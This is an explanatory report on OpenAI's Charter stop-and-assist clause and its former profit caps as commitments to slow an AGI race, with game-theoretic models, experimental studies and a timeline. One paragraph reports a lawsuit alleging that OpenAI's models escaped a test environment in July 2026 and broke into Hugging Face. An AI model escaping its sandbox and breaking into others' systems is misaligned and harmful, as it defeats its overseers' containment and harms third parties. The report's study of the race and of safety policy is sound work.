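# OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause and profit caps as promises to slow a race to AGI

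## OpenAI's two promises and the race they were meant to slow

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter also promises that if another project with good values and a serious approach to safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. This promise is usually called the stop-and-assist clause, though insiders also called it "merge and assist".

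OpenAI made a second promise in March 2019, when it created a business that could take money from investors. A profit cap limited what each investor and employee could earn, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Both promises can serve as race-dampening commitments, meaning promises made in advance that lower a developer's incentive to trade safety for speed.

Only the stop-and-assist clause survives, at least on paper. OpenAI removed the profit caps in October 2025, when it reorganized the business with the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The agreements behind that reorganization require the company to adopt the Charter as its principles, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the change. The campaign has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the clause. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman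 (2026), listed five principles for the company's work, and the clause is not among them.

### The fear of a race to AGI

Suppose three laboratories are each a year or two from AGI, and each believes that the first to build it will take most of the profit and much of the influence over what comes next. Each also knows that before anyone can rely on a powerful new system, staff have to test it for dangerous abilities, try to break its safeguards and find out why it sometimes behaves oddly. That work takes months and may add little to what the system can do. A laboratory that spends six months on it may find that a rival spent the same six months training something stronger. So each has a reason to shorten the work, and a stronger reason if it suspects the others of doing the same. All three might prefer that everyone take the six months, but none can bring that about alone, and a laboratory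 that slows down by itself may let a less careful one take the lead.

Laboratories can race without being greedy or reckless. One that sincerely believes it is the most careful of the three may feel the most pressure to race, because it sees a rival's victory as a danger to everyone as well as a loss to itself.

Laboratories race partly because of what they hope to gain by winning and partly because they fear what will happen if someone else wins. The stop-and-assist clause mainly addresses the fear. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome", so a careful rival's success need not count as OpenAI's failure. The profit cap addresses the hope of gain, since profit beyond a certain point would no longer go to investors and employees.

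In its Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It did not object to competition before that stage, and the Charter also said that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. The plan was to compete as hard as anyone until close to the end and, if the right kind of rival was ahead by then, to stop competing and help it. This was awkward, because a company that has to be at the front to have influence adds to the pressure on everyone else for as long as it stays there.

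On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, raised the worry again in an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared safety standards across the industry. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said in the essay that it had suspended the training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, that the pause carried a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. Another passage, which appears in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, presents shared standards as the way to avoid putting cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". Readers may discount OpenAI's account because the company is describing its own sacrifice, but it is close to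 the textbook case of a developer that slows down, puts itself at a disadvantage, and cannot tell whether anyone else is slowing down too.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI two weeks before the essay appeared, over a July 2026 incident in which the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If he is right, safety gave way to speed at OpenAI itself. But this is a plaintiff's allegation, and a company with no rivals could also be careless in pursuit of growth, so the suit is weak evidence that the race was the cause.

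### From nonprofit laboratory to OpenAI LP

None of this was prominent at the start. When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December, it described "a non-profit artificial intelligence research company" whose work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A nonprofit may earn money, but it has no owners to pay and must use what it has for its stated purpose. OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Brockman was chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever directed the research. The founders did not mention a race, but they hoped to grow an institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", which is roughly what OpenAI later promised in the clause.

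OpenAI also seemed to have enough money. Its backers, including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of that in the next few years.

That expectation lasted little more than three years. In announcing the new business, OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It would need to invest "billions of dollars" in cloud computing, supercomputers, and hiring and keeping talented people. Donations on that scale are hard to raise, and a nonprofit cannot sell shares or offer researchers a stake in future profits, as a start-up can.

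OpenAI responded by creating a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. The nonprofit was the general partner, which runs the business. Investors and employees were limited partners, who contribute money or work for an agreed share of the profit but don't manage the business. Most of the staff, about 100 people, moved to the partnership.

The nonprofit's board had enough control to dismiss Altman in November 2023, although a staff revolt brought him back. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Parmy Olson (2026) observes that the board's new members now press the company harder to deliver returns to investors.

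Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and its total had passed $13 billion by 2024, according to a scholar of nonprofit accountability writing in The Conversation in February 2026. The scholar also noted that OpenAI still described its mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in its US tax filings for 2022 and 2023. OpenAI dropped the phrase in its filing for 2024.

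Musk and OpenAI dispute whether the change of form broke a promise. Musk, who had left the board in February 2018, sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI and Altman had broken a commitment to keep the laboratory a nonprofit (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's side replied that no such promise had ever existed. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), a federal judge dismissed the claims in May 2026 because Musk had waited too long to file. The dismissal left open whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

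### What OpenAI promised

The clause's first sentence says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The second leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a triggering condition. OpenAI's leaders now talk as if they have passed that point. Brockman closed the September 2026 launch briefing for the company's GPT-6 Astra model by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to an Axios report relayed by the critical newsletter Tech Trenches in *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

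Under the cap OpenAI announced in 2019, investors and employees could receive "a capped return" if the company succeeded, with any "excess returns" going to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested. OpenAI agreed on a cap with each limited partner in advance and expected later investors to accept lower multiples. It also expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees, so that most of the wealth from AGI would go to the nonprofit.

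In 2019, OpenAI said it capped profits so that it could raise capital and attract staff while still serving its mission, and so that most of the value would benefit everyone. These reasons had little to do with racing, but OpenAI connected the cap to the race in a later passage about safety. There it restated the stop-and-assist clause and said that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors then received less or nothing at all, because a race between rivals would make it difficult to put safety first.

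The two promises could have conflicted, because an investor who has paid for a chance at a hundredfold return has every reason to object when the company gives up the race and goes to work for the winner. OpenAI told its investors beforehand that this might happen and that they might get nothing. The wording had changed slightly by then, from a commitment to assist to a willingness to merge, but it still clearly put the promise to stop racing ahead of investors' returns.

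OpenAI also wrote that priority into its contracts. The paperwork for investors and employees began with a large purple box of warnings, and everyone signed an agreement that the partnership's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake at once, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

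OpenAI described the duty to the Charter as the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put the interests of someone else, or a purpose, ahead of one's own. Company directors owe it to the company and its shareholders, and charity directors owe it to the charity and its mission. OpenAI had gone further in the Charter, declaring that its primary fiduciary duty was "to humanity".

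OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, has run the business since October 2025. It has ordinary shareholders, but its directors must also consider other interests, such as those of society and the environment. The scholar in The Conversation points out that the board itself decides how to weigh those interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation at the same time, holds about a quarter of the shares and appoints the company's directors.

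A promise of this kind can slow a race only if other people believe it. Economists and game theorists call a promise a credible commitment when the people who make it will still have good reason to keep it when the time comes, often because breaking it would do them serious harm or be impossible. OpenAI's two promises are hard to make credible because both take effect only when keeping them has become expensive. The clause would require OpenAI to stop competing after it had spent billions and perhaps still thought it could win. A cap takes nothing from investors until profits are enormous, and by then lifting it would be worth a great deal of money to them. OpenAI also left itself room to change the arrangement. In 2019 it described itself as committed "legally and personally" to the mission, but it wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", referring to the structure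 meant to protect that mission. A rival deciding whether it could safely slow down would have had to guess how much of the arrangement that sentence covered.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI introduces itself as a nonprofit research company |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes the Charter, with the stop-and-assist clause |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP and the profit caps |
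| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a further multibillion-dollar investment |
| November 2023 | The nonprofit's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days |
| December 2024 | OpenAI proposes to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares |
| May 2025 | OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control of the business |
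| October 2025 | OpenAI completes the recapitalization and removes the caps |
| April 2026 | Altman publishes *Our principles*; OpenAI and Microsoft amend their contract |
| May 2026 | A federal judge dismisses Musk's claims against OpenAI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra and later pauses training of its most capable models |
| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI; Altman and Brockman call for shared safety standards |

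## How sharing or limiting the winnings changes the incentive to race

A laboratory deciding how much safety work to skip weighs three amounts: what it receives if it wins the race, what it receives if a careful rival wins, and what it loses if the winner's system causes a disaster. A profit cap lowers the first. With the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI tried to raise the second by counting a careful rival's success as its own. Both measures narrow the gap between winning and losing, but their effects differ, and under some conditions a cap has no effect at all.

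### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written five years before OpenAI's Charter, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. The other teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities, because those teams never finish.

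A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s and one then lowers its level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster slightly more likely. The gain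 and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to zero with two teams, but only from 80 percent to 60 percent with five. Enmity therefore matters a great deal, but a race among many teams can stay dangerous even when enmity is moderate.

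Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects, and that merging would also reduce the number of competitors. OpenAI's clause closely resembles that advice, since it promised to help a rival with similar aims and would have left one fewer competitor in the race.

Enmity describes how much teams mind losing, but it combines several payoffs. A team might have a high e because winning would make it rich, because losing would leave it with nothing, or because a disaster would be little worse for it than coming second. A profit cap changes only the reward for winning, so seeing what a cap does requires separating the payoffs.

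### A worked example with two laboratories

The model below is an illustration made for this report. It uses the simplest case of *Racing to the Precipice*, with two teams, but replaces enmity with separate payoffs.

Two equal labs each choose a level of corner-cutting, r, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of disaster if that lab wins. Lab 1 wins with probability 1/2 + k(r1 − r2), where k measures how much cutting corners helps a lab win. With k = 1, a lab whose r is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 60 percent of the time. A lab that wins safely gets W, a lab that loses to a safe winner gets L, and both labs get −D if there is a disaster.

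If p is lab 1's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

p × [(1 − r1)W − r1D] + (1 − p) × [(1 − r2)L − r2D]

Now suppose both labs have settled on the same r, and lab 1 considers cutting corners a little more. Its chance of winning goes up at the rate k. The chance of disaster is the same whoever wins, so all it gains by winning is the difference between W and L, and only if the system turns out to be safe. This makes the benefit k(1 − r)(W − L). The cost comes from the half of cases in which lab 1 would have won anyway, where a bit more corner-cutting sometimes turns a gain of W into a loss of D. That cost is (W + D)/2. Setting the two equal gives

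1 − r = (W + D) / (2k(W − L))

If the right-hand side reaches 1 or more, neither lab cuts any corners. Here are some results with k = 1.

| Case | W | L | D | Corner-cutting r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, disaster costs nothing extra | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Loser gets 25 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Winner hands 25 to the loser | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Disaster costs each lab 20 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0.40 |
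| Winner's payoff capped at 50, disaster costs nothing extra | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Winner's payoff capped at 50, disaster costs 20 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 0.30 |

If the winner gets 100, giving the loser 25 from outside money cuts the chance of disaster by a third. If the winner pays the 25 instead, the chance falls by half, because winning also becomes less attractive. Once the winner gives the loser a third of the prize, neither lab has a reason to cut corners.

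The cap is less reliable because halving W leaves r unchanged when a lab loses only the prize in a disaster. A smaller prize gives a lab less to gain by cutting corners but also less to lose if it wins and its system fails, and the two changes cancel out. When D is 20, they no longer cancel. The gap between winning and losing still falls by half, from 100 to 50, but the gap between a safe win and a disaster falls only from 120 to 70, so caution becomes relatively more valuable.

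More generally, a lower W reduces corner-cutting only if L + D is greater than zero, meaning that the lab prefers a rival's safe win to a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* describes this as enmity below 1. A cap on winnings doesn't reduce corner-cutting by a lab that sees defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, which is the kind of lab people would most like to restrain.

The exact figures are only illustrative. If cutting corners brought twice the advantage (k = 2), two labs with L and D at zero would choose r = 0.75, and giving the loser 25 would lower this only to 0.67. The model also leaves out harm to everyone except the two labs, which would be most of the harm in a real disaster.

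### Sharing the prize in later models

In the worked example, a worse disaster makes labs more careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gets the opposite result by modeling a later moment in the race, when two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The leader pays an investment cost I and, if the system is safe, keeps most of a prize V, while the follower gets a share S. If there is a disaster, both players lose D, whoever deployed.

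The size of the disaster, D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it drops out of the comparison between them. A player will deploy first once V exceeds I / (π(1 − 2S)), where π is the chance that the system is safe. Tan calls the range in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region because it makes deploying a worse bet without changing the incentive to deploy first.

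The two models differ on whether waiting makes anyone safer. In the worked example, a careful lab that wins produces a safer system. Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys an equally dangerous system, so holding back protects nobody. A lab that believes this about its rivals has little reason to be careful, however much it fears a catastrophe. People inside the labs tend to describe their position in roughly this way.

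Sharing the prize still works under Tan's assumptions. As the follower's share approaches one half, the prize needed to trigger a rush grows without limit. Something short of an equal split can be enough to bring deployment back to the point that would be best for the two players together, and the required share is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

For illustration, suppose the investment is 10, the chance of safety is 80 percent, and each player would lose 100 in a disaster. If the follower gets nothing, a player rushes once the prize passes 12.5, though the pair would do better to wait until it reaches 62.5. Giving the follower 40 percent of the prize makes a player wait until 62.5 as well. The share has to rise as the possible disaster gets worse, so a fixed percentage agreed years in advance could easily turn out too low. Tan suggests arranging the sharing through a windfall clause, a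 promise to give away part of any extraordinary profit.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a numerical model of a race between three labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Finishing sooner improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. The losers keep the rest of their business, but in a catastrophe every lab loses everything. In the baseline, where the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser, the labs spend half their computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

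If the winner ends up with only twice as much as each loser, the labs spend about 8 percent on research and the chance of catastrophe drops to 49 percent. If the winner gets ten times as much, the labs race at the maximum speed the model allows, and the chance rises to 81 percent. If arriving early made no difference to who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent.

These results depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chose how strongly the market rewards speed so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research. With 25 percent instead, competition for the prize accounts for less of the danger. If the final stretch to superhuman AI takes less than about 13 months, no reward for speed makes the labs settle on spending half their computing power on research.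 Still, the size of the prize matters a lot here, even though it never falls to zero.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) get a similar result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two governments that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage over the loser, the less severe a catastrophe has to seem to the governments for a mutual pause to be stable. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

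The agreement among several models is only modest support for sharing, because all of them are built on the assumptions that developers calculate and that coming first brings a reward. Evidence of what people do would be better. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half steps for more immediate pay. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback that could wipe out the winnings, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

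The experimenters had expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The opponent's behavior mattered most, and players were more likely to choose unsafe development after the other player had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, which fits the idea that fear of losing drives a race. But the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The experimenters had not planned this analysis in advance, and the effect of a player's position was barely significant in one version and not significant in another.

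The experiment also kept the prize rules the same for everyone, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same kind of game. The winner took a prize of 100, and the players split it only if they tied. Neither study tests whether people would slow down if the loser got more.

### What a cap on profits leaves untouched

A profit cap changes behaviour only if someone expects to earn more than the cap, which for OpenAI's first investors was 100 times their investment. By Tan's formula, a prize of 100 times the investment is worth rushing for even if the system has only slightly more than a 1 percent chance of being safe. The lower caps planned for later investors could have changed behaviour at lower expected returns.

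The lab also needs something else to lose, as in the worked example with D at 20. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a "nothing left to lose" effect, in which firms that already face severe background danger expect so little from the future that a bit more risk hardly matters to them. A start-up that will go bankrupt unless it wins is in a similar position. OpenAI in 2019 arguably had a reputation and a mission to protect, but a cap doesn't give such concerns to a lab that lacks them.

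The profit cap limited investors' returns, but the excess went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Winning the race was therefore worth as much as before to the people with the final say. An organization that plans to spend a vast fortune on everyone's behalf has a reason to want it, and may feel more justified in racing to get it.

The cap plausibly weakened one source of pressure on OpenAI, since investors with less to gain should push less hard for speed. Profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit, whose directors would not have kept the money themselves. But the cap only changed who would receive those profits and did not reduce the total OpenAI stood to gain.

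A lab that thinks itself more careful than its rival has a reason beyond money to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This is the cost of a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two labs' chances of safety. Suppose, in the earlier example where a disaster cost 100, a lab thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 percent. The premium is 20, which exceeds the investment of 10, so the lab would deploy first even if the commercial prize were worth nothing, and no limit on profits could stop it.

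Finally, OpenAI capped only itself. In the worked example, if each lab would lose 20 in a disaster and only one of the two accepts a cap of 50, the capped lab chooses r = 0.34 and the other chooses 0.37. Both are below the 0.40 they would choose with no caps, because each lab has less reason to cut corners when its rival cuts fewer. But both are above the 0.30 they would choose if both accepted the cap. Gan finds the same pattern when labs slow down instead of capping profits. If one of the three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only part of the way, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule that bound all three would lower it to 6 percent.

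### What the stop-and-assist clause could change

The clause looks more promising than the profit caps, because raising the loser's payoff, L, reduces the incentive to race under a wider range of conditions than lowering the winner's. But the clause gave OpenAI no share of the rival's profits for helping. A case-by-case agreement might have included some payment, though nobody could count on that in advance. So the clause raised L only for people who cared about the mission no matter who fulfilled it. That could describe many of OpenAI's researchers in 2018, but most investors would be unlikely to feel that way.

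Caring about the mission this way can still have some effect. Suppose one lab in the worked example values a rival's safe win at 25 and the other values it at nothing, with W at 100 and D at zero. The first lab chooses r = 0.41 and the other 0.45, instead of 0.50 each. The improvement is small because the other lab still has as much to lose from coming second. OpenAI promised to help a rival that pulled ahead, but promised that rival nothing special if OpenAI reached AGI first. The promise may even have made leading more attractive, since the leader could hope to gain OpenAI's staff and computers as well.

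The clause also covered only "value-aligned, safety-conscious" projects. This limit is sensible, because nobody should want OpenAI to help a reckless developer finish faster, but it means that the clause offered the least where the pressure to race was greatest. The saviour premium, the extra value OpenAI would place on winning because it trusted itself more than its rival, was large when it thought the rival careless, and the clause didn't apply to such rivals. There was no premium when OpenAI trusted a rival as much as itself.

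The best argument for the stop-and-assist clause is probably its effect on the leader. In one version of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, with an enmity of 1. The leader keeps its safety level at only 0.2, because the second team could otherwise overtake it by taking more risks. If the second team withdraws, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5, because its nearest rival is then much further back. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call Subversion, where the leading country wants to pause but the one behind sees a chance to overtake it. A believable promise from the follower not to try would remove this problem.

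The benefit comes from having one fewer competitor, not from OpenAI's generosity, so a bankruptcy might have much the same effect. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs and 75 percent with three. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing the same resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed, and that consolidation can help in some circumstances.

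But OpenAI promised to assist the leader as well as leave the race, and these calculations don't include that assistance. The labs in Gan's model keep the same computing power when the number of competitors changes, so the result doesn't cover one lab handing its chips and engineers to another. A leader with a comfortable lead and twice the resources could use them to improve safety or to finish sooner. OpenAI's promise didn't specify which, and the leader would feel some pressure to choose speed if another serious competitor were still in the race.

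Arguably, the promise to stop and assist could even make the leader less careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, they can restrain themselves without any outside rule, because a disaster would end the profits of both. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can last. The paper also shows that the threat of a future race can persuade firms to hold back now, and a firm that has promised to stop competing has given up that threat. A leader that knows its closest rival will join it whatever it does has one less reason to behave well. OpenAI guarded against this by requiring the leader to be safety-conscious,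 but that would work only if OpenAI were willing to refuse a leader that wasn't.

To apply its clause, OpenAI would need to know enough about a rival's progress to judge whether it has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The models also differ on whether such knowledge makes races safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that it makes them more dangerous. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when neither team knows its own or the other's capability and 67 percent when each knows both. In that model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond continuously, and secrecy is harmful because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Real laboratories watch each other and adjust all the time, so the second model is probably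 closer to their situation. It suggests that a promise like OpenAI's would work better if laboratories could see more of what their rivals were building.

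## What the stop-and-assist clause says and leaves open

Before it could keep its promise, OpenAI would have to make other decisions besides judging a rival's progress. The clause is two sentences long, about fifty words, and OpenAI did not say in the Charter who would make any of these decisions. By default they would fall to its board and chief executive, who would be deciding whether their own company should stop competing.

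### Where the clause came from

OpenAI published the Charter without saying who wrote it. It described the document as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the organization. The clearest evidence about the clause concerns Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while he worked there. According to a summary of the article in the newsletter Tech Brew, the notes show that Amodei argued for the clause. Tech Brew describes the clause as a duty to donate OpenAI's resources to the rival, which is stronger than the Charter's word "assist". According to a passage of the article quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety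 demands during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, with keeping the clause at the top. Altman agreed to the demand, but the final deal gave Microsoft the power to block mergers.

Amodei left in 2020 to start a competitor, so he is not a neutral witness, and his notes show that he wanted the clause, not that he wrote it. His concern does match the reason OpenAI gave in the Charter, which was the fear that a race late in AGI development would leave no time for precautions. OpenAI may also have wanted the clause to help it recruit. It attracted people partly through its commitment to safety, and some programmers took large pay cuts to work there. A promise to give up the race for safety would have appealed to them.

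### Which rivals would qualify

OpenAI promised to help only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, which rules out a reckless leader. The word "project" is broad enough to cover a company, a university group or a government program. OpenAI did not require the rival to be a nonprofit or to have made a similar promise.

The clause also did not say whose values the rival would have to share. The natural reading is OpenAI's own. The Charter describes these in general terms, such as using AGI for the benefit of all and avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power", and nearly every large AI company would claim to agree with them. A stricter test would be based on what the rival had bound itself to do, for example whether its owners could overrule its safety staff. "Safety-conscious" is also hard to apply, because a lab can worry sincerely about safety and still not know how to make its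 system safe. OpenAI could have asked for a published safety plan or an outside inspection, but did not.

The people deciding whether a project qualifies would be judging their own competitor, and some of them would have old grievances. According to thezvi's account of the New Yorker article, Altman persuaded Musk to fund OpenAI by arguing that Google should not be the one to build AGI, so OpenAI began with the view that the leading project was the wrong one. There are grievances with Anthropic too, though it might look like a better candidate because Amodei, the clause's best-known advocate, runs it. Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", and Altman says he accused Amodei and his sister of "political behavior" when they worked for him.

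The answer could also depend on who is on the board. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that OpenAI's directors approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic shortly after they dismissed Altman in November 2023. It is hard to imagine Altman proposing the same thing.

A careful Chinese lab would be an even harder case. The clause's wording doesn't exclude one, but even Amodei wrote in September 2026 that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. An American company that handed its technology to a Chinese one would probably face opposition from its own government, whatever the Charter required.

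### How close is close enough

The phrase "comes close to building AGI" relies on the Charter's loose definition of AGI. People could argue for years about which work counts as "most economically valuable work", or whether a system that often needs human help is "highly autonomous". The clause would at least take effect before a rival finished, when help could still make the system safer.

The example trigger, a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years, is more precise. If a rival's chance of finishing is the same every month, a 50 percent chance within two years means only about a 29 percent chance within the first. OpenAI would have to stop while the rival still had nearly an even chance of missing the two-year mark. Stopping that early is good for safety but would be painful for a company that thinks it can still win.

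OpenAI wrote only that a typical condition "might be" a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and it did not say whose estimate would count. Suppose it asks three forecasters, who answer 20, 55 and 60 percent. The middle answer meets the condition, but the average, 45 percent, does not. "Success" could also mean either building AGI or building it safely, and a rival might have a 60 percent chance of the first but only a 30 percent chance of the second. OpenAI would be tempted to underestimate the rival's chances, while a rival that wanted OpenAI's chips and one fewer competitor would be tempted to exaggerate them.

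"Before we do" means the rival has to be ahead, but OpenAI set no minimum lead. Suppose a rival has a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 55 percent chance. Both are past the example threshold. If each lab's chance stays the same every month and neither affects the other, the rival would finish first only about 53 percent of the time. OpenAI's investors could reasonably object to withdrawing over such a small difference. Yet judging by the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a withdrawal would do the most good in a close race.

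OpenAI promised to assist "this project", in the singular, and did not say what it would do if two or three rivals qualified at the same time. It would have to pick one, and the others would then face a stronger competitor.

### What stopping and assisting could mean

OpenAI promised to "stop competing" more than four years before it released ChatGPT. It now competes for subscribers, business customers, engineers and chips, so the promise could mean that it would stop training stronger models but keep selling existing ones, or that it would leave the market. OpenAI also did not say how long it would stay out, or whether it could return if the rival got stuck or abandoned its safety commitments. Because the trigger is set at roughly even odds of success, a rival getting stuck is a likely outcome.

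"Start assisting" could take several forms. A merger would be the most complete, because one owner would control both sets of researchers and chips, so neither side could restart the race alone. It fits the nickname "merge and assist" and the willingness to merge that OpenAI expressed in 2019. It would also need the most permissions, from shareholders, any investor with a right to block it, and the competition authorities.

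OpenAI could instead hand over people or computing power. It cannot make its researchers work for another company, and some might take what they know to a third lab. Computing power is easier to lend, but the amount matters. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which was working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker, in a passage thezvi quotes, that it received between 1 and 2 percent. A competitor would have even less to rely on than OpenAI's own staff did, because OpenAI promised it help without saying how much.

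A licence would let the rival use OpenAI's models, code or training methods. OpenAI could grant one quickly and keep everything it had, but that means a licence would not amount to stopping. It would also be hard to reverse, because OpenAI could not take back what the rival's engineers had learned.

OpenAI could end a training run in a day without anyone else's consent. Stopping would ease some of the competitive pressure on the leading project but would not directly help it. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that it can stop, although it did not do so for a rival's sake.

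OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", which kept it free to choose among these forms. This was sensible in 2018, when nobody could know which lab would lead or what it would need. But any agreement would need the consent of the rival, which had promised nothing and might refuse help to keep a competitor's staff away from its secrets. OpenAI did not say whether it would still stop competing if the talks failed. It would have to if the first sentence of the clause stands alone, but if the second sentence qualifies the first, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to stop without a deal.

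### OpenAI's reason to stay in front

The Charter also requires OpenAI to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which works against the clause. OpenAI expected AI to affect society broadly before AGI, and said it would "strive to lead" in areas close to its mission.

OpenAI gave little argument for staying in front, but the case is easy to make. A lab that cares about safety may have little influence if it lags behind, even if its ideas are good. Whoever builds the strongest systems decides how to release them and which precautions to take, and governments tend to ask those people for advice. Safety researchers also need strong models to test their methods on, and a lab without such models depends on its rivals for access.

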